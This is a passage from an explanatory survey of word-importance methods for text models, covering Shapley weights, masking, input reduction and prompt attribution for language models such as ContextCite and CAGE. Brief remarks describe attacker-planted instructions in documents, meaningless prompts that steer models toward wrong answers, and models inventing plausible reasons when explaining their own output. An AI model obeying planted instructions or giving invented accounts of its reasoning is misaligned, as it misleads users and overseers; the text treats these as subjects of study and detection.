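- A word that is missing from the text gets 0.
- If the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

Their method, KernelSHAP, obtains these scores from LIME's regression by dropping the limit on the number of words and weighting a copy that keeps k of n words by

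π(k) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. For a ten-word text, a copy with one word deleted and a copy with only one word left both get a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five words gets 0.0014. LIME would give the nearly empty copy much less weight than the nearly complete one. KernelSHAP also gives the full text and the empty text infinite weight, so the line has to match the model exactly at both. For "not good" this forces the scores to add up to 1, and least squares then splits the remaining error evenly, which again gives 1.5 and −0.5.

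LIME with w = 1 also gave these numbers, but only because the example has two words. The choice of weights matters for longer texts, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reported that the Shapley weights and LIME's weights divide nonlinear effects quite differently.

The three properties don't determine what v(S) should be when some words are absent. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the words in S, which requires averaging over everything the missing words could have been. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) points out that the values then explain the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. To simplify the calculation, Lundberg and Lee allow the missing features to vary independently of the rest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this gives the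 same values only if the features are independent. The words of a sentence are not independent. For example, "York" is much more likely after "New" than elsewhere.

### Access, cost and chance

Word deletion, LIME and KernelSHAP need only a system's outputs, so they work on the many commercial systems that don't provide gradients. If a system returns text without probabilities, you have to compare its answers, which can vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) therefore defines a token's importance by how the whole distribution of answers changes when that token is changed.

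Perturbation methods need many runs of the model. For a 200-word review, a gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass, word deletion takes 201 forward passes, and LIME takes 5,000 with default settings. Exact Shapley values would need 2²⁰⁰ altered copies of the review, so KernelSHAP uses only a sample of them. The runs don't depend on one another, so a computer can process many at once. Explaining a small classifier's prediction takes little time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop for a random forest with 1,000 trees.

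Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared methods using the same amount of compute for each, typically 1,000 forward and backward passes. One of their tests kept only the highest-scoring words, between 5% and 50% of the text, and measured how far BERT's confidence in its prediction fell. On SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, confidence fell by 20 percentage points with LIME's words and by 44 with those from integrated gradients. When they instead tried random sets of words and kept the best one, confidence did not fall at all. The test favours random search, which directly optimizes the quantity being measured. Still, if the aim is to find a few words that are enough for the prediction, fitting a linear model, as LIME does, seems a poor use of 1,000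 passes.

Because LIME and KernelSHAP choose their copies at random, two runs on the same text can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to this, since copies that differ greatly from the original get little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as popular despite "documented instability across repeated runs". *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that Shapley estimates for text also vary a lot with the random seed, and vary more for longer texts, which need more samples.

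The variation shrinks as the number of copies grows. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores settle around fixed values, but the number of copies their theorem requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that 5,000 are. A simple check is to run LIME several times and distrust any score that changes sign.

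Researchers have proposed many fixes. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the LIME variants and sorts them by the part of the algorithm they change and the problem they address, including instability. *Beyond Surface Alignment* instead trains a second model to predict the Shapley values without running the classifier again. This is much faster and removes the variation between runs, but a stable score can still be wrong, and repeating the calculation would no longer reveal the error.

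A model that generates text also adds randomness. *llmSHAP* (2025) found that storing one answer for each set of words preserves the properties of Shapley values. Drawing several answers reduces the noise but doesn't guarantee that the scores add up correctly.

### Deleting or masking

One can remove a word by deleting it, which shortens the text, or by replacing it with a mask token, as in BERT's original training. One can also replace its embedding with zeros or stop the network's other positions from attending to it.

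Deleting a word and masking it can give different results. Deleting "not" from "not good" changes the score from 1 to −2, so "not" gets 3. Replacing "not" with a mask token shows the model that some word precedes "good", and that word might be "not". Suppose the model treats the hidden word as "not" with a probability of 10% and otherwise as a word that makes no difference. The score is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.7, so "not" gets 2.7.

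Hase and colleagues measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when tokens are removed in different ways. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on SNLI and on film reviews, ten times each with different random seeds, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Accuracy fell least when they replaced tokens with mask tokens or blocked attention to them. Deleting tokens was up to 4.7 points worse for RoBERTa on film reviews, and replacing them with zero embeddings was up to 10.5 points worse for BERT.

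They also tried using another model to fill the gaps with plausible words and averaging the classifier's predictions over the results. This was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. They interpret a loss of accuracy as a sign that the input has become unlike the training data, but here the new words may instead have made the original label wrong. Filling the gap in "The film was …" with "great" produces natural text, but the label would be wrong if the original review was negative.

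*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces a word in the prompt, such as "green" in "He is a green hand", with a mask token. It claims that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. That is plausible for a model trained to fill such gaps, but much less clear for one trained only to predict the next token, because a mask token in the middle of a sentence would be unusual input for it.

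### Is the masked text too strange to learn from?

The most serious objection to perturbation methods is that the shortened texts are unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on whole sentences may make erratic predictions on "movie bad", and its confidence may fall because the text is strange rather than because an important word is missing.

Hase and colleagues think this version of the objection is not quite right. For a given trained model, the cause of the fall is clear, because replacing the words changed the output. Their own objection is that people expect highlights to reflect what the model learned from its data about each word. On inputs that the data did not cover, the output also depends on chance factors, such as the random numbers with which training began.

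They give the example of a BERT classifier trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data, so the dictionary doesn't determine what the classifier will predict for it. Suppose the classifier gives "fine" a probability of 0.8 of being positive. If the lone mask token gets 0.5, "fine" scores 0.3. If it gets 0.9, "fine" scores −0.1 and appears to be evidence against "positive".

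Plain gradients avoid this problem because they describe the model at the real text, but integrated gradients do not.

One reply is to replace the deleted words with realistic ones. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, keep LIME's masks and regression but ask a large language model to fill the gaps, leaving all other words untouched. For half of the copies it chooses words that should preserve the predicted label, and for the other half words that should change it. Twenty copies per text were enough, and a single request to the language model produced all twenty. They explained BERT's predictions on 150 texts and compared the scores with words that human annotators had marked. The numbers below give the chance that a marked word outranks an unmarked one, so random scores would get about 0.5:

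| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to its broken texts. But if these only added noise, LIME would score about 0.5. Its score of 0.255 means that it consistently ranked the marked words low, which needs another explanation. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and LIME-LLM may have an advantage on this measure because it tends to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and because the language model has already learned which words tend to indicate a label. The results show that realistic replacements give more convincing highlights, but not that these highlights better reflect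 how BERT made its predictions.

Another solution is to train the classifier on masked text as well. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between ways of removing a word almost disappeared. The random seed may still have some influence, but the classifier has now learned from data how to handle missing words.

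*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to Steerling-8B, a text generator with 8 billion parameters. Its developers mask anywhere from none to all of the tokens at random and train the model to restore them, so gaps are familiar input "by construction". According to the developers' own figures, it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Familiarity with gaps does not by itself show that the resulting word-importance scores are accurate. Such training also doesn't help explain an existing model, because retraining that model on masked text produces a different one, which may rely on different words.

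## What is left when the unimportant words are removed?

If word highlights show which words a prediction depends on, deleting the lowest-scoring words should leave the ones that matter. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a procedure called input reduction. The models made the same predictions with most of their original confidence, though the remaining text was often just one or two words that made no sense to people.

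### Removing one word at a time

Feng and colleagues measure a word's importance by word deletion, which they estimate with gradient times input. They report that the estimate selects the same words for removal as real deletions would. The algorithm is short:

1. Record the model's prediction for the full text.
2. Score every remaining word by its importance for that prediction.
3. Remove the word with the lowest score and run the model again.
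4. If the prediction is the same, go back to step 2. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

Words with negative scores go first, which is one reason why confidence can rise as the text gets shorter.

Always removing the lowest-scoring word may not produce the shortest text. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once and may remove any of the k lowest-scoring words. They set k to 5 and lowered it as the text shrank, so that with four words left, only the lowest-scoring one could be removed.

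The experiments covered three tasks. In SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the model marks the words in a paragraph that answer a question. In SNLI, it judges how a second sentence relates to a first, and in VQA, it answers questions about images. Input reduction removed words only from the question or the second sentence, leaving the paragraph, first sentence or image unchanged. All three models processed text with LSTMs, a design older than the transformer.

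One SQuAD paragraph says that John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla money for a lighting system, but Tesla spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. Removing the unimportant words from the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" left only "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Another paragraph says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The model gave the correct answer, Stanford University, at every step below. It predicts where the answer begins and ends, so there are two confidence values.

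| Question | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

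The algorithm removes "Broncos" first, and without it nobody can tell which team the question is about. The model's confidence hardly changes until the algorithm removes "Where" five steps later. The answer still stays the same, which is all the algorithm requires, so the model doesn't always have high confidence on a reduced text.

### Could a person still answer?

The reduced texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence was slightly lower than on the full texts for SQuAD and SNLI, and higher for VQA.

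For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had got right. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original texts and another with the reduced ones. Workers also saw each original next to two shortened versions and chose between them. One version came from input reduction, and the other had random words removed to reach the same length. All numbers are percentages except SQuAD accuracy, which is an F1 score and gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one.

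| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred input reduction to random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

Outside VQA, people's choices were split almost evenly, so the words selected using the model's scores looked about as random to them as words selected by chance.

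People were far less accurate with the reduced texts on SQuAD and on SNLI's entailment pairs. But they still recognized 60.6% of the contradictions, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%. A single word can be informative, as when "sleeping" follows a sentence about people dancing and suggests a contradiction. In other cases the model's label makes no sense for the reduced text. For example, the model labelled "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction of "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street". It kept that label, with a confidence of 0.706, when the second sentence was reduced to "dancing", although the first sentence says that people are dancing.

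### Overconfidence and shifting highlights

Feng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that neural models are overconfident on meaningless inputs. Every training text has a correct answer, so the model never learns to assign low confidence when a text has none. Image classifiers can likewise assign high confidence to pictures of pure noise.

On this account, word deletion would give "Broncos" a low score because the network really does make little use of the word, not because the highlights are wrong. However, word deletion only tests the effect of removing a word from the full text. If the network's predictions become unreasonable only after several words are gone, word deletion won't reveal it, but input reduction may.

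Input reduction gave similar results on copies of the SQuAD model saved after each round of training, which suggests that overfitting late in training didn't cause the overconfidence. Rescaling all of a model's confidence values to match its accuracy on average wouldn't help either, since this doesn't correct the values for particular inputs.

The second explanation is that removing an unimportant word shifts the highlights on the remaining words. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step, but became the least important once the least important word was removed.

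A small change to the two-word model reproduces this. Let the score for "negative" be s = 3ng − 3g, so that "good" alone scores −3 and the other three texts score 0. Deleting "good" from "not good" leaves the score at 0, so "good" has an importance of 0. Deleting "not" instead lowers the score to −3, so "not" has an importance of 3. But after "good" is removed, deleting "not" no longer changes the score, so the importance of "not" drops to 0. The gradient for "not" is 3g, so it depends only on whether "good" is present.

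Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity because it depends on second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient for one word changes as another word changes. The scores for the full text may therefore be a poor guide to which words will matter after five have been removed, and the words that survive needn't be the ones originally highlighted.

### Teaching the model to be unsure

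If overconfidence is the problem, one can train it away. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the training set and then trained each model further to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum runs over ordinary examples x with correct answers y. The second runs over the reduced texts x̃. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally probable. The constant λ sets the weight of the second sum and is 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI.

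Accuracy on full SQuAD questions rose from 77.41 to 78.03, and the reduced questions grew from an average of 2.27 words to 4.97. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Reduced texts grew less on SNLI, from 1.50 to 2.20 words, and on VQA, from 2.30 to 2.87. People's F1 score on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, and 62.75% now preferred them to randomly shortened ones of the same length. The gains on SNLI were small, and accuracy on neutral pairs fell by about 2 points.

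Training on randomly shortened texts did not lengthen the reduced texts, so it matters which words are removed. But training on the reduced texts directly penalizes confidence on texts like "did", which should make the algorithm stop earlier. It also produces a different model, so the longer remaining texts don't explain what the original model did.

### Do the remaining words explain the prediction?

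The surviving words may not be the reason for the original prediction. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) treated them as the reason when it applied input reduction to a BERT model that judges the sentiment towards a particular thing mentioned in a review. In the examples it discusses, most of the reduced texts were meaningful. But the procedure never removed the words that named the thing, and a person can often judge sentiment from a single strong adjective too. SQuAD is a harder test because a question usually needs several words.

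The remaining words are enough for the model to give the same answer, but the model may not have relied on them when the other words were present, and other words might also have been enough. For example, either "awful" or "dreadful" is enough in the earlier review that contains both. Input reduction removes one and keeps the other, so the user sees only one of the two reasons.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a method that would find both. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of words that keeps the model's output f above a chosen threshold τ when all other words are masked. The search works as follows:

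1. Mask the words one by one, each time choosing the word whose loss lowers f least, until none is left.
2. Bring words back in reverse order until f reaches τ. These words are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset and repeat the search on the rest, until the rest can't reach τ.

Unlike input reduction, the search doesn't stop when f first falls below the threshold, because f may rise above it again as more words are removed. For "awful" and "dreadful" it returns two subsets of one word each. For "not good" in the original two-word model, with τ = 0.7, it returns both words together, since "not" alone gives a probability of 0.5 and "good" alone gives 0.12. This seems a better description than any single number per word. But finding the first subset for a 200-word review takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

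The method also returns nothing if the model makes the same decision with every word masked. Input reduction lacks this check, which would be useful in the Tesla example. The network still had the whole paragraph, and if it would have picked "Colorado Springs experiments" for almost any question, or with no question at all, as it might have, then "did" doesn't explain the answer.

On beer reviews, Carter and colleagues mostly found sensible subsets of words, such as "grapefruit, mango, pineapple" for a good aroma. Selections of the same length by LIME or integrated gradients often failed to keep the prediction above the threshold, though this comparison favours Carter and colleagues' method, which searches for subsets that do. The sentences that human annotators marked were often not enough to keep the prediction above the threshold either.

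### A fault in the model, or just a strange input?

Input reduction can also be read as exposing a fault in the model. The "Broncos" example supports this reading well, because the reduced question no longer identifies the team, yet the model is no less confident in its answer. This is a defect regardless of how the original answer is explained.

The fault may lie partly in the training data. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained new image classifiers on pictures with 95% of their pixels masked. An earlier classifier had chosen the remaining pixels, which made little sense to people. On equally sparse test pictures, the new classifiers were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones are on full pictures, so the remaining pixels contained real regularities of the dataset, though the choice of pixels may itself have revealed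 some information about the label. Carter, Jain and colleagues point out that Feng and colleagues did not check whether their leftover words were also regularities of the dataset.

A more sceptical reading is that "did" is so unlike the questions in the training data that the model's answer to it reveals little about the original prediction. If the answer depended mostly on accidents of training, other models should match it only by chance. But when Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI texts to a network with a different architecture, it made the same prediction for 81.3% of them, far more than expected by chance. The subsets from the beer reviews usually failed to transfer between two networks, but that test was harder because the second network had to reach a high threshold rather than choose the same label out of three.

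*On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre et al., 2020) repeated the experiment with two pretrained transformers, BERT and XLNet. Short fragments of a question were still enough to preserve the answer, and they transferred across random seeds and datasets. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of a single training run, although models that give the same answer when the question is reduced to "did" may all be relying on the paragraph.

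Longpre and colleagues doubt that overconfidence or biased data explains the results. In their experiments too, the entropy penalty lengthened the reduced questions, but it did not help the models generalize. A model can therefore behave more reasonably on fragments without improving at its actual task.

### Shortened prompts for large language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment, with confidence scores and human readers, on a recent large language model. The closest study is *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* by Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), who shortened a prompt whose worked examples show how to turn programming requests into logical expressions. They used delta debugging, an algorithm from software testing that cuts the text into pieces, tries keeping only one piece or dropping one, and moves to smaller pieces when neither works. A shorter prompt counted as a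 success only if the model gave the same logical expressions as before for two test inquiries, and did so again on a second run.

Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, an average of 65.3% of the characters could be removed, with individual runs ranging from 38.4% to 87.3%. Labels and logical expressions tended to remain while ordinary prose was removed. This remainder makes much more sense than "did", but the study covers one prompt and did not measure confidence.

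How much text a model can spare depends heavily on the task. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FrugalPrompt*, used a small BERT model to score the tokens and gave Llama-3 8B only the top 60%. Its accuracy on sentiment barely changed, from 0.949 to 0.942, while its success rate on mathematical reasoning fell from 0.786 to 0.243. They also derive an upper limit on the damage from deleting q tokens at once:

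damage ≤ C Σ s_i + (γ/2) q(q − 1)

Here s_i are the scores of the deleted tokens, C converts a score into the most harm that deleting that token alone can do, and γ limits the extra harm from deleting any two tokens together. Deleting q tokens involves q(q − 1)/2 pairs, so deleting a group of individually unimportant tokens can do a lot of harm. Input reduction guards against this by recomputing the scores after every removal.

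Large models can lose accuracy when words are removed without regard to their importance to the model. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed words by grammatical class. Accuracy fell across the eight models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and dropped to single digits in the worst cases. Input reduction, by contrast, searches for a fragment that preserves the prediction, so its success shows only that such a fragment exists.

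Meaningless prompts can work well if someone searches for them. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that worked examples pruned into "gibberish" gave nearly state-of-the-art results. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), strings of digits, punctuation and consonants were at least as good as coherent but irrelevant prompts at raising a model's accuracy or steering it towards wrong answers. The strings could not make the model always choose option A, which required a natural-language prompt.

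## How are prompt words scored when the model writes text?

A classifier returns one label, so its score or probability is the obvious number to explain. A language model that writes a 200-token answer makes 200 predictions in a row. Each is a classification over the vocabulary, so gradients, word deletion and LIME still apply, but the analyst first has to choose which number to explain.

### One token, a whole answer or a comparison

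Let x be the prompt and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the answer. The simplest target is the log-probability of a single token, given everything before it:

log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

For a whole answer, these terms add up:

log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Log probabilities are summed because multiplying the probabilities directly can give a very small number. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Computing the sum takes only one forward pass because the answer already exists. To test a shortened prompt, one scores the same answer again instead of generating a new one.

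Users often doubt only one sentence of an answer, so *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) lets them select a statement. The sum then runs over only that statement's tokens, and everything the model wrote before it stays in place.

A contrastive explanation compares the token a that the model produced with an alternative b:

log p(a | …) − log p(b | …) = s_a − s_b

The softmax total cancels in the log ratio of two outputs' probabilities, which leaves the difference between their logits. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) similarly compared a classifier's label with one other label. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended three existing methods to language models. They expected the comparison to be especially useful there because language models have so many possible outputs.

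One of their prompts is "Can you stop the dog from". Suppose a model continues with "barking", and that deleting a word changes the probabilities as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | p("barking") | p("crying") |
|---|---|---|
| full | 0.40 | 0.010 |
| without "from" | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| without "dog" | 0.08 | 0.040 |

If the target is the log-probability of "barking", "from" scores 2.3 and "dog" scores 1.6. If the target is the log-probability of "barking" minus that of "crying", "from" scores 0 and "dog" scores 3.0. The word "from" makes both verbs more probable by the same factor, so it doesn't help explain the choice between them. It would matter a lot if "barking" were compared with "bark". If the answer continues "barking at night", scoring the whole answer may highlight an earlier sentence about the neighbours' sleep, which has more to do with "night" than with "barking".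 All these highlights can be correct, so each needs a label that states its target.

### From tokens to sentences

A 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer give 200,000 pairs of input and output tokens, plus 19,900 pairs within the answer, which is too many scores to read. Many of the scores would also concern spelling or grammar, such as how the second half of a split word depends on the first half.

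Most methods therefore group tokens into sentences, paragraphs or documents. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, average the token scores over each pair of sentences. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, add up the token scores within each prompt sentence when they test gradient and attention methods. Whether scores are averaged or added can change the ranking. For example, a 30-token sentence with an average score of 0.1 has a sum of 3, so it ranks above a 5-token sentence with a sum of 2, even though the shorter sentence has a higher average of 0.4.

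Perturbation methods avoid this choice because they can delete a whole sentence at once, which also takes fewer runs than deleting each word separately. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces computation further by scoring groups of sources before single ones, and by using a smaller model to select which sources to test on the large one. These shortcuts make the scores somewhat less accurate.

### Regression over the parts of a prompt

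ContextCite adapts LIME's regression to prompts that contain documents and a question:

1. Split the documents into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random mask v that keeps or removes each source with equal probability.
3. Run the model on the remaining sources, the question and the original answer R, and record f(v), the probability of R.
4. Convert f(v) to log-odds, log(f / (1 − f)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
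5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for n masks.
6. Fit a linear model with the Lasso. The weight of each source is its score.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every copy the same weight, however much text is missing, and the average copy is missing half its sources. This helps when two sentences state the same fact. Deleting one sentence at a time would miss their effect, as with "awful" and "dreadful", but in half of the random copies one of the two is already missing, so the regression gives each about half of the credit.

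A few dozen copies are often enough because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 masked copies of a 98-sentence context. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), a follow-up by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, argues that linear models, which assume that effects add up in this way, often predict the effect of removing sources well, although the assumption seems strong.

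The original tests of ContextCite used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets for question answering and summarization. They measured how far a statement's log-probability fell when the one, three or five highest-scoring sources were removed, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradient norms, text similarity and single deletions throughout. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. The correlation test somewhat favours ContextCite, because its regression learns to predict the effects of the same kind of random removal.

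Cohen-Wang and colleagues stress that a source can cause a statement without supporting it. If the model misreads a sentence, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, while ContextCite should point to the misread sentence. ContextCite can also reveal an instruction an attacker has hidden in a document. In their tests of such attacks, the planted text was the highest-scoring source more than 95% of the time.

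### When the API returns only text

ContextCite needs no gradients, but it needs the model's probability for an answer that the user supplies. If an API returns only text, the user has to generate a new answer from every shortened prompt and measure how much of the original statement it retains. Rezaee and colleagues adapted LIME in this way. Their prompts averaged about 15 sentences, and each explanation used 1,000 queries, the limit they had set.

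One proposed method does most of its querying in advance. It collects the target model's replies to 20,000 queries and trains a small network to recognize which prompts and replies belong together. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen reply sentence, without further queries. LIME would use the same total number of queries to explain 20 prompts. However, the method learns what usually goes together across many conversations and doesn't check whether removing a sentence would change a particular reply.

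One comparison of the methods used short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. Two new texts were then generated, one from only the facts a method selected and one from only the remaining facts. A separate model scored how far each new text implied the original sentence, and a larger gap between the two scores is better. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.149 for LIME with access to probabilities, 0.131 for the text-only LIME and 0.108 for the new method, so losing the probabilities did little harm here.

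One can also ask the model which sentences it used. Rezaee and colleagues object that this relies on the process one wants to check, and that the model may invent plausible reasons. Their results are mixed. Llama's explanations of its own output had a gap of only 0.066, but Gemma-2-9B's reached 0.289, better than the text-only LIME (0.250) and the new method (0.228).

### Scores that pass through the model's reasoning

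Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the prompt affects the answer partly through text the model has already written. For example, given the prompt "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 5 pens. How many are left?", a model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". If we delete the sentence about the boxes but leave "3 × 4 = 12" in place, the model can still work out the 7, so that sentence gets a low score even though the answer depends on it.

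Walker and Ewetz address this with a method called CAGE, which builds an attribution graph. An existing method, such as word deletion or integrated gradients, first scores how strongly each generated token or sentence depends on everything before it. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest so that the scores for each generated part add up to 1. For the example, the result might look like this (again with invented numbers, and leaving out the question):

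| Generated text | Boxes sentence | Giving sentence | "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| "12 − 5 = 7" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The last line depends on "3 × 4 = 12" with a weight of 0.5, and CAGE passes this weight on to the prompt. The boxes sentence gets 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the giving sentence gets 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. For longer chains, write A for the table of direct scores, with one row and one column for every part of the prompt and the output. The total influence is

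Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The term A contains the direct effects, A² the effects through one intermediate part, A³ those through two, and so on. The series ends because no text can depend on text that comes later.

Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as a picture of the network's internal computation. Dropping the negative scores means a sentence can't count against an answer. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping these scores, or leaving out the division, could make the totals grow extremely large or change sign, and usually gave worse results. A drawback of the division is that the prompt's scores for any output always add up to 1, even if the model wrote that output almost entirely from what it learned in training.

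They tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using five ways to compute the direct scores. One dataset consisted of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. Attribution coverage is the share of relevant prompt sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the total score, so higher is better. RISE removes prompt sentences in order of their scores, highest first, and measures the area under the curve of the output's probability. Here lower is better, because removing important sentences should make the probability fall quickly. With sentence deletion as the underlying method, the results were:

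| Model | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | RISE, direct | RISE, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.237 | 0.420 | 0.289 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.191 | 0.442 | 0.238 | 0.184 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

Coverage improved in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. RISE and MAS, a related metric, improved in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, though some gains were tiny, such as from 0.185 to 0.184. The RISE results are better evidence of faithfulness than the coverage results, because a method gets higher coverage by spreading its scores evenly over the sentences needed to solve the problem, and the model may not have used those sentences evenly.

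*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the direct effect of every earlier part on every later one. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence or step at a time, records the mean log-probability per token of each later step, and fits a linear model for each step. It uses the same runs for every step, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. By default, and without a penalty on the weights, the linear model fits exactly and returns the plain deletion scores. Regression adds information only when some runs remove several parts at once. In tests on four reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT predicted the models' behaviour better than an earlier masking method and better than asking a language model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it beat the masking method by up to 15–30%,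 depending on the model.

All this assumes that the written reasoning matters for the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) checks this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence, adding "Therefore, the final answer is", and recording the model's answer and its confidence. If the model is confident of its final answer early on, the later steps may contribute little. The paper's analysis excludes cases where the model was right without any reasoning. In those cases, a graph that passes scores back through the reasoning could be misleading.

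### A flaw in the tests

Removing whole words or sentences produces unusual prompts, so Zhao and Shan proposed two gentler tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Both treat each token's importance score, which lies between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with that probability and otherwise replaces it with zeros, then measures how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the originals. Soft-NC removes each token with that probability and measures how much the output changes. A good method of scoring tokens should do well on both tests.

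*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in these tests. A method whose scores are higher on average keeps more words in Soft-NS and removes more words in Soft-NC, so it can do better without ranking the words any better. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on Soft-NS, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089. Random scores beat every established method in that comparison.

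Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed value π. With α = 2, for example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, and their average falls from 0.5 to 0.36. The order of the scores stays the same, but every method keeps or removes the same expected number of words. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

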